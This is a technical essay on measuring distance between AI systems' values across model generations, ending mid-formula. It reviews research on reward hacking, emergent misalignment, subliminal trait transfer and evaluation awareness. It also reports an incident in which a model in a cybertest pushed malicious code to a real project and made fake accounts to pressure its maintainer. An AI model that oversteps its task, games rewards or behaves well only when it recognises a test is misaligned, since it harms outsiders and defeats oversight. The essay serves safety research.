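The KL divergence from P to Q, KL(P, Q), measures how fast somebody watching P's answers would gather evidence that they don't come from Q. Developers often use it in training to keep a model close to an earlier version. But it isn't a metric, because it isn't symmetric and it violates the triangle inequality. Here KL(P, Q) is about 0.37, while KL(Q, P) is about 0.51. If a third system, R, asks with probability 0.1, the divergence from P to R is 1.76, but the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R add up to only 0.88. KL divergence can also be infinite. If Q always asked first, KL(P, Q) would be infinite, however rarely P failed to ask. The contraction theorem therefore doesn't apply to KL divergence as it stands. A small KL divergence does guarantee a small total variation, of at most √(KL/2), which is 0.43 here.

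One system's probabilities can be turned into the other's by moving probability between answers. Multiply each amount moved by the distance between the two answers, and add up the results. The *Wasserstein* distance is the smallest total possible. If asking and deleting are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is 0.4, and if they are 10 apart, it is 4. With only two answers, it is total variation multiplied by the distance between the answers. With more answers, it can be small when two systems paraphrase each other. Suppose one system always asks "May I delete the backups?" and another always asks "Is it OK to delete the backups?" Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but their Wasserstein distance is close to 0 if the two questions count as close. Someone has to decide whether they do, just as Debreu's distance between preferences needs a distance between outcomes.

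### Choosing and weighting situations

So far we have compared P and Q on a single request. To compare whole systems, we have to choose a set of situations and decide how much each one counts.

Suppose two systems give different responses one time in 10,000. If you weight situations by how often they come up, the average total variation is only 0.0001, but in ten million uses the systems will differ about 1,000 times. Whether those differences matter depends on their consequences, which the average doesn't measure.

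Two very different systems can have the same average distance from a perfect system. One might fail at random with probability 1 in 10,000 in every situation. The other might always fail on one rare kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of all requests, and behave perfectly otherwise. The largest distance in any situation is 0.0001 for the first system and 1 for the second. An attacker who discovers the rare request can send nothing else, which raises the second system's average distance to 1 as well.

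Taking the maximum difference over every conceivable input makes nearly all distances close to 1, because almost any two complex systems will respond differently to some string of gibberish. The definition therefore has to specify which situations count, and behaviour alone can't determine that.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

The situations a system meets also depend on what it did earlier. For example, an agent might work on a company's servers for 10,000 steps. At any step it can give itself administrator rights, which it then keeps. The agent's old version does this with probability 1 in 100,000 per step and the new version with probability 1 in 1,000. In every situation, the total variation distance between their action distributions is below 0.001. Yet the old version spends about 5% of its time with administrator rights on average, and the new one about 90%.

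*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares these two ways of measuring behaviour. A policy's *action distribution* is the probability that it takes each action in a given state. Its *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a system trained on a proxy for the true reward scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a new policy for moving away from a trusted "base" policy, so they must choose which distance to penalise.

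Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for occupancy measures, and prove that for almost any divergence between action distributions, no such guarantee is possible. The reason is that a policy's return depends on its occupancy measure μ and the reward function R:

J = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a).

If two policies have nearly the same occupancy measure, they get nearly the same return under any reward function of limited size, including the true one that nobody has managed to write down. With rewards between 0 and 1, their average rewards differ by at most the total variation between their occupancy measures. For the two versions of the server agent, that is 0.85, which leaves room for a disaster. The action distance of 0.001 gives no such warning. (You can get a bound from action distances by multiplying by the number of steps. Two systems whose actions differ by at most 0.001 have at most a 1%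 chance of parting ways within 10 steps, but after 1,000 steps the bound says nothing.)

The theorem itself uses the χ² divergence, which compares how much time the new policy and the base policy spend on each state and action. It takes the ratio of the two, averages it over the new policy's time, and subtracts 1. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, then

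true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The proof treats the part of the proxy that doesn't match the true reward as an error, with variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A new policy can exploit this error only by spending more time where the error is large, and χ² limits this shift. For the server agent, χ² is about 16. With r = 0.9, the theorem rules out a loss in true reward only if the proxy reward has risen by at least about 1.7 standard deviations.

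Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both kinds of penalty in simulations. In one simulation, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for glucose and traffic.

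| | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Penalty on action distance | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| Penalty on occupancy distance | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results, but in two of the three simulations only the occupancy penalty improved on the base policy. These results use the best strength of each penalty, judged by the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't have.

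For a chatbot that answers a single message, the two distances are equivalent, because its answer doesn't affect which message it gets next. They are no longer equivalent when a model acts over many steps, as AI agents do.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that visits states the base policy never visited, because χ² is then infinite. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, illustrate this limit by training a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In unvisited states, that reward can be arbitrarily bad. Elsewhere, their method beat the earlier one on worst-case reward, and their bound can be somewhat tighter. With r = 0.9, χ² = 2 and a proxy gain of 1, it guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.43. But both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one is no better at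 ruling out a loss.

Staying close to old behaviour can also prevent improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any strength of distance penalty would rank a truly good policy above both a cautious starting policy and one that hacks the reward. In one of four small grid worlds, no strength did so in any training run. In another, some strength worked in 40% or 100% of runs, depending on how the policies chose their actions. When the good policy and the hacking policy are both far from the starting policy, distance alone can't distinguish them.

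*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a related result for methods such as drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one that scores highest on a proxy. Under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as the KL divergence from the original model grows. It may rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a given KL divergence can come with either a gain or a loss in true reward.

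Total variation distance between occupancy measures comes closest to what a contraction argument needs, because it is a metric on those measures and bounds the loss of reward. But it is only a pseudometric on policies, because different policies can be at distance zero. For example, two systems that differ only in how they would respond to a shutdown attempt are at distance zero until someone tries to shut them down.

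### Test suites

In practice, people estimate behavioural distance with a finite set of tests, which gives only a pseudometric. A developer who keeps retraining a lineage until it passes can bring the measured distance to zero without changing anything that the tests miss.

If two systems agree on every test in an independent random sample of actual uses, this limits how often they are likely to differ. But detecting rare differences takes many tests. Two systems that differ once in 10,000 uses have a 90% chance of agreeing on all of 1,000 random tests, and it takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching a difference. This also assumes that systems behave the same way in tests as in use. That is true of thermometers, but may not be true of a system that can tell when it is being tested.

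### Systems that recognise tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model was meant to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how it instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attack failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people or organisations.

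In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning from the other runs, which gives only a rough indication of why the models held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
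|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate, so the distance between them on that measure is zero. But perceived practical obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 held back, so the two might behave quite differently where attacking is easier.

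Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed.

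Suppose the sceptical explanation is right, and Mythos 5.1 is just as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacks when it suspects a test. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That seems a lot for awareness alone to explain, though a model may not write down every suspicion, and a mixture of test awareness and reduced willingness to attack would easily fit the figures.

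Awareness can also inflate the attack rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in real use, so its 32% attack rate could be too high. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, so the improvement among Anthropic's models isn't a general trend. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating attacks in simulations as important evidence of misalignment. After all, Mythos 5 wrongly described a real maintainer as simulated in the original incident.

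The results also depended heavily on where a test began. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original task from a summary written just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, using simulated responses instead of the real internet. From that point, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, while Opus 5.5 never did. The first three models rarely or never got that far in the 100 challenges, so a distance based on the challenges puts them close to Opus 5.5, but one based on the resumed task puts them much further away.

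When the researchers added enough evidence to the summary and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked when they let it continue from the same summary. A test suite made of questions would therefore have placed it close to a well-behaved system.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema distinguishes awareness of being tested from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same whether or not one believes there is a test. A system can be fully aware that it is being tested and still be invariant. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed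 the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

One can express the missing number as a distance. Let η be the distance between a system's behaviour when it believes it is being tested and its behaviour in the same situations when it doesn't. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two systems in real use is at most

(distance on tests) + η₁ + η₂.

If two systems are 0.01 apart on tests, and each system's behaviour in use is a distance η = 0.1 from its behaviour on tests, the two could be 0.21 apart in use. More testing of the same kind wouldn't reduce the 0.2 that comes from η. To estimate η, researchers need records of real use or tests that the system can't recognise as tests, and such tests get harder to build as models improve.

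### Whether values are more than dispositions

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knew how a system would behave in every situation would know everything about its values. On the *dispositional* view, to have a value is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle analysed much of mental life this way in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and Daniel Dennett has argued that a system has a desire if attributing the desire to it is a good way to predict what it does. If they are correct, a behavioural distance over the right situations is itself a distance between values.

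It is then hard to say which situations should count. If every possible input counts, almost any system is disposed to do almost anything, because some input would make it do so. If only ordinary use counts, a system that would seize power once it could succeed has the same values as one that never would. Mythos 5.1 rarely started an attack but often finished one that was under way. Whether this disposition is part of its values depends on whether situations with a half-finished attack count, and they probably should if AI agents will take over each other's work.

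A distance could count only situations in which the system is well informed and nobody is manipulating it. That excludes gibberish inputs, but also deception and pressure, which a system in use will face. For a chain of successors, the most important situations may be ones where a much more powerful system resists correction, and nobody can yet stage those realistically.

A test can also change the disposition it is meant to reveal. In 1994, the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and switches the wire off, so that every test finds it dead. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test is similar, except that it may fail to recognise one. Defenders of the dispositional view can accept this and say that only the system's behaviour in the real situation counts, but a tester can observe only its behaviour in an imitation.

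The rival view is that values are internal states, which cause behaviour only in combination with beliefs and abilities. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. An AI system could likewise conceal a goal. If it would do so in every possible situation, the two views differ on whether the goal exists, but the goal does no harm either way. The difference matters in practice when a goal would affect behaviour only in situations nobody has tested. In that case, the rival view at least gives researchers a reason to examine the system's internals as well as its behaviour.

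On this view, similar behaviour is only evidence of similar values, and models with the same values can behave differently. Mythos 5 might have attacked because it believed that the maintainer was simulated, or because it cared more about finishing the task than about harming a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding statements to the summary that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, the model more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16, it still attacked in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack then stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. These results count against the explanation that the model believed the maintainer was simulated, but not conclusively, because what a model says when asked may not match what it relies on in the middle of a long task.

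Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good values when a system with bad values is more likely to behave just as well. Suppose a system with good values always passes a test. If a system with bad values passes only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of good values by 100. If it recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies them by about 1.1. The measured behaviour is identical in both cases, so as successors get better at recognising tests, the same small distance becomes weaker evidence that their values are close.

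Growing ability causes the opposite error. A system that used to hold back because it couldn't get past an obstacle may attack once it can, even though its values haven't changed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The distance between the two models' behaviour would then be real and dangerous, but mostly measure a difference in ability.

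## Distances between model parameters

The simplest way to compare the insides of two neural networks is to compare their *parameters*, or weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. A model with 7 billion parameters is a point in a space of 7 billion dimensions. Anyone with the files for two such models can compute the straight-line (L2) distance between them in one pass.

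This distance easily meets the formal requirements of the contraction theorem, because it is a true metric and the space is complete. It also doesn't require choosing a list of outcomes, an environment or a set of tests. Two models at distance zero have the same weights, so they respond the same way to every input, including untested ones. But when the distance is above zero, its size is a poor measure of how differently the models behave.

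### Different weights, same behaviour

A hidden unit is a small step in the network's calculation, between input and output. A ReLU unit, a common type, multiplies its input x by an incoming weight a, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by an outgoing weight b, so it contributes b · max(0, a·x).

A unit with incoming weight a = 2 and outgoing weight b = 3 contributes 6 when x = 1. Multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 gives a = 2,000 and b = 0.003. The unit's contribution stays the same for every input, but the two parameter settings are 1,998 apart. Changing b from 0.003 to −0.003 then moves the parameters by only 0.006, but changes the contribution at x = 1 from 6 to −6.

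In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this rescaling can make a "flat" minimum, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the error, as sharp as you like without changing any of the network's outputs. Many researchers had thought that networks perform better on new data if training ends at a flat minimum. The proof implies that most measures of flatness depend partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights represents the network, and so does the L2 distance.

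Current language models mostly use other kinds of unit, but they have a similar symmetry. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes dividing some of the weights that feed each hidden unit by their overall size and multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by the same amount, which leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

Reordering a network's hidden units also leaves its output unchanged. Suppose a network has two hidden units, with incoming and outgoing weights (2, 3) and (5, −1), and adds their contributions. For x = 1 its output is 6 − 5 = 1. Swapping the units gives a network with the same output at a Euclidean distance of 7.07 from the original. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all with identical behaviour.

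This can make a contraction misleading. Suppose developers make each generation by averaging the previous generation's weights with those of a fixed reference model. Averaging halves every distance, so the process is a contraction with k = 0.5 and converges to the reference model. Let the reference be the two-unit network and the first generation its swapped copy.

| Generation | Distance from reference | Output for x = 1 (reference gives 1) |
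|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 2.4 |

The first system is the farthest away but behaves perfectly. Its successor is half as far away and has the largest error in the lineage.

If the weights stay within a fixed size, a small enough change in them guarantees a small change in output. But the guarantee weakens with depth. If each of 30 layers can at worst double a disturbance, a change near the input can grow by a factor of about a billion before it reaches the output. A bound on harm based on this guarantee would need a similarly large Lipschitz constant L.

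### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one bad habit can change its behaviour on many unrelated tasks, an effect they called *emergent misalignment* (published as Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unflagged security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as advising a user to hire a hitman, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When they trained GPT-4.1 in the same way, it gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

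Three controls suggest that the flawed code alone doesn't explain this. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, nor did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the misalignment depends on the intent the training data seem to imply.

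The rates depend heavily on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions and that the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a replication on nine open models, in which training on insecure code raised the rate only from 0.07% to 0.68%. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational control failed, because models trained on the "educational" version gave 4.5 to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code.

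The numbers of training examples and steps don't determine how far a model's weights move, because that also depends on the size of each step. Training on a small dataset of six thousand examples can still move the weights a long way if the steps are large. Betley and colleagues found that, in one Qwen model, training on secure and insecure code began to have different effects on misalignment after about 40 steps, but that count doesn't show how far the weights had moved.

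*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues found that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in a model's weights than becoming misaligned only on the narrow task. If so, parameter distance ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order, because the broadly misaligned model is closer to the original than the narrowly misaligned one.

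Nadaf's measurements suggest one reason why the length of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Nadaf took published misaligned versions of the Qwen model, found the main directions in which their weights had moved, and measured how sharply a behavioural loss curves along them. The total curvature was about seven times that of a matching set of random directions, so a step of a given length changes the loss about seven times as much, on average, in one of the main directions as in a random one. The measurements cover only one model and one training method.

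### Traits that pass between related models

The best argument for looking at parameters anyway comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues also reported in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw out every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student" that starts from the same base model on the remaining lists, without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

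Nature Asia, a news service of the journal's publisher, reports that students of a misaligned teacher also produced harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. This is a problem for distances based on behaviour. Someone reading the datasets would see no difference between the owl-loving teacher's numbers and another teacher's, and the same numbers would have much less effect on a student built on another model.

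Cloud and colleagues have a theorem that helps to explain why a shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from the student's by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes with each weight. Suppose the student takes one small step to reduce the squared gap. Its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

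δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are about.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the network has some extra outputs that the teacher's training does not target. These outputs change as a side effect when the teacher learns the digits. The student is trained only to copy the extra outputs on random noise, but it still learns to classify digits without having seen any.

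For small enough steps, the theorem gives a weak contraction, in which the student's distance from the teacher never grows. But the student moves towards the teacher whether the teacher is good or bad. The distance doesn't shrink along directions that don't affect the outputs on the training data (those with Jδ = 0), which always include the rescalings that leave every output unchanged. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the proof covers only one step from the shared start and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction.

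Parameter distance describes the experiments with instructions less well than the theorem suggests. In those experiments, the teacher is the base model with an extra sentence in its prompt, so teacher and student start at distance zero. As the student acquires the teacher's preference for owls, its weights move away from the teacher's.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what teacher and student need to have in common for subliminal learning, using Pythia and OLMo models and teachers whose weights had been changed by training. The table shows the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and how far these students' preference exceeded that of their matched controls.

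| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
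| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer is by far the strongest when the teacher and student come from the same model. In Pythia, starting the original training from the same random weights also helps. In OLMo, sharing those starting weights doesn't help, and sharing the training data seems to help slightly more. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from lists of numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

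Starting from the same point in parameter space doesn't guarantee transfer either. When Tang and colleagues started the teacher and student from the same early stage of the original training, little of the preference passed between them. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. With the full-probability method, the smallest Pythia model they used passed a preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Metrics are symmetric, so no metric can explain this difference by itself.

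If you reorder the student's hidden units, its raw distance from the teacher becomes large, but it still learns exactly as much from the same data, because gradient descent doesn't depend on how the units are numbered. So raw distance can't be what matters, and a better candidate is whether the two networks use corresponding internal directions for the same things. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student picks up a direction in the teacher's internal activity that has much the same effect as the instruction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured this in 30 students. On average, the change inside the student had a cosine of 0.63 with the change that the instruction causes (1 would mean the same direction), and the student had moved 26% of the way.

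Researchers have disputed how robust the effect is. Most experiments use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small addition that can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. The number of directions is called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually vanished if they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing.

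Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect isn't limited to adapters. The study also confirms that transfer is stronger between related models. After training on a million lists written by a Qwen model, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few per cent.

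Feng and colleagues also found that limiting how far the weights move can cause a model to pick up a trait it otherwise wouldn't. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 adapter picked up no preference for cats. When they added a penalty that pulls the adapter's weights towards zero, the student named the cat 78% of the time. A developer who limits parameter distance to keep a successor's values unchanged could therefore change them, at least for simple traits like this one.

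Still, weights carry information about the effects of further training that present behaviour doesn't. *Prior Action Control* equalised the scale of its models' weights because rescaling them can change how fast a network trains, even when every output stays the same. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have different successors after the same further training. A transmission map defined on behaviour alone would then have two outputs for one input, a problem that defining it on weights would avoid.

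### Aligning units and weighting directions

One way to repair the distance is to remove the symmetries before measuring. This works well in principle for reorderings. You try every ordering of one network's units and keep the smallest distance to the other network. This smallest distance is still symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and it is zero between shuffled copies. But a layer of a language model has thousands of units, so any practical program has to use a good match instead of the best one.

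The same method fails for rescaling. The units (2, 3) and (2, −3) do opposite things, but multiplying the incoming weight by a thousand and dividing the outgoing weight by a thousand turns them into (2,000, 0.003) and (2,000, −0.003), which are only 0.006 apart. With a multiplier of a million, the gap is 0.000006. If you search all rescalings for the closest pair, every such unit is at distance zero from its opposite. *Prior Action Control* avoids this by fixing the scale first. With every incoming weight set to 1, the two units become (1, 6) and (1, −6), which are 12 apart.

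Even perfectly aligning two models' parameters removes only the differences that never matter. The distance between them still doesn't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one of the same length.

*Fisher information* distance addresses this by weighting each direction according to its effect on the output. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½ · δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. The distance between two models is the length of the shortest path between them, using F to measure each small step. A rescaling has length zero because the output stays the same along the way. Dinh and colleagues point out that any metric on the weights that reflects behaviour must be singular, meaning that it is zero along some directions. Fisher distance is therefore only a pseudometric. It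 may still separate shuffled copies, since a path from one to the other may have to pass through networks that behave differently.

The Fisher distance also depends on which inputs you average over, so it brings back the problem of choosing situations. It is a behavioural distance written in terms of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix F has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

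Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared several of these measures. They trained a small network on two tasks, telling odd digits from even ones and recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, in various ways, and recorded how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table gives the share of the variation in this forgetting that a simple curve fitted to each measure explains.

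| Measure of change from the original network | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original's outputs | 96% |
| Total variation between outputs | 80% |
| Weights, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Weights, spectral norm (largest stretch of any input) | 58% |
| Internal activations, straight-line distance | 55% |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

Fisher weighting predicts forgetting better than the plain sum of changes, but much less well than comparing outputs with KL divergence, even though Shenfeld and colleagues measured those outputs only on the digits. They also found that counting changed weights can mislead. Reinforcement learning seemed to leave most weights untouched, but only because the usual number format rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the networks performed identically and the untouched weights disappeared. However,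 forgetting how to recognise clothes isn't a change of values, and in language models KL divergence explained less of the variation in forgetting, at 71%.

### Comparing internal representations

A network's *representations* are the patterns of activity that an input produces inside it. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, align the patterns as closely as they can, and measure the remaining difference. This distance doesn't depend on how the units are numbered, as long as the alignment allows reordering, and it works for networks with different numbers of weights.

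The distance between two models' weights can't stand in for the distance between their values. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six models before and after training to improve their reasoning. Across twelve comparisons, the median correlation between how much a layer's weights changed and how much its internal organisation changed was −0.014, effectively zero.

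A small representation distance also does not guarantee good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by adding a training penalty on its distance from the original model. One version penalised differences in internal activations, and another penalised the KL divergence between outputs. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions.

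| Harmful training data | No penalty | Penalty on activations | Penalty on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% |

The penalty on activations had almost no effect. The KL penalty worked, but it also hurt performance on a harmless task that required new behaviour. The task was arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, and the model scored at most 1% with the KL penalty and at least 30% without it.

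Activations may matter a great deal to a model's values, but only along a few directions. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and blocked them throughout training on harmful data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. The model also stopped learning the narrow bad habit, so the block wasn't very selective. A change in a few directions can easily have little effect on a distance computed over all of a model's thousands of internal dimensions. A distance computed over only the relevant directions might track values much better, but someone would first have to find those directions and check that they are still the relevant ones in the next generation.

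### Successors with a different architecture

Parameter distance requires both models to have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and units. A list of 7 billion parameters can't be subtracted from a list of 70 billion. If one network fits inside the other, you can pad the smaller one with zeros, but there are many ways to place it, and they give different distances. For most differences in architecture, there is no natural way to match the parameters.

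A contraction claim in parameter space can therefore cover repeated retraining of one model, but not a lineage in which developers change the architecture between generations. It isn't false of such a lineage; it can't even be stated. Representation distances can sometimes bridge the gap. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) mapped the internal patterns associated with flattery and with repetitive text, and could partly line the maps up across model families. But it also found that training with rewards changed these behaviours while leaving the maps largely intact, so two generations could look close on the map and still act differently. (Whether different systems share any common space of values is a wider problem.)

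Traits can also pass between models from different families. When Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Pythia teachers, 14% of the students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 2.5 percentage points. The effect is weak, but it means one model can influence another's preferences even where the distance between their parameters is undefined.

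## How one process can look stable or unstable under different distances

Researchers can compare the same AI systems by their rankings, rewards, behaviour or weights, and the resulting distances often give conflicting results. A contraction argument needs only one distance under which errors shrink, so someone making the argument can search for one and, if nothing restricts the choice, will nearly always find it.

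### A distance for almost any process

Bessaga (1959), in *On the converse of Banach "fixed-point principle"*, proved a converse of Banach's theorem. Cobzaş states it for a map T from a set to itself, with no distance given in advance. If T has exactly one fixed point, and no other point ever returns to itself after any number of steps, then for every k between 0 and 1, some complete metric on the set makes T a contraction with factor k.

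Such a metric is easy to build. The fixed point gets height 0. In every other lineage, one member gets height 1, its successor k, the next k², and so on, with 1/k for its predecessor. (If the lineage reaches the fixed point, the member with height 1 is the last one before it.) These heights never conflict, because no lineage returns to an earlier point. The distance between two different points is the sum of their heights, as if every path between them ran through the fixed point. Going through a third point never makes the distance shorter. The space is complete, because a sequence of different points can get arbitrarily close to one another only if their heights go to zero, and then it converges to the fixed point. Applying T multiplies every height by k or reduces it to 0, so T is a contraction.

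In this metric, a system's distance from the target depends only on how far along its lineage it is, so even a lineage whose values get steadily worse approaches the target as time passes. The claim that *some* distance makes a process a contraction therefore means only that the process has no cycles and exactly one stable set of values.

A simple formula does the same for a process that doubles every error. Let the right values be 0 on the number line, and let the transmission map be x → 2x. Measure distance by

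d(x, y) = |1/x − 1/y|,

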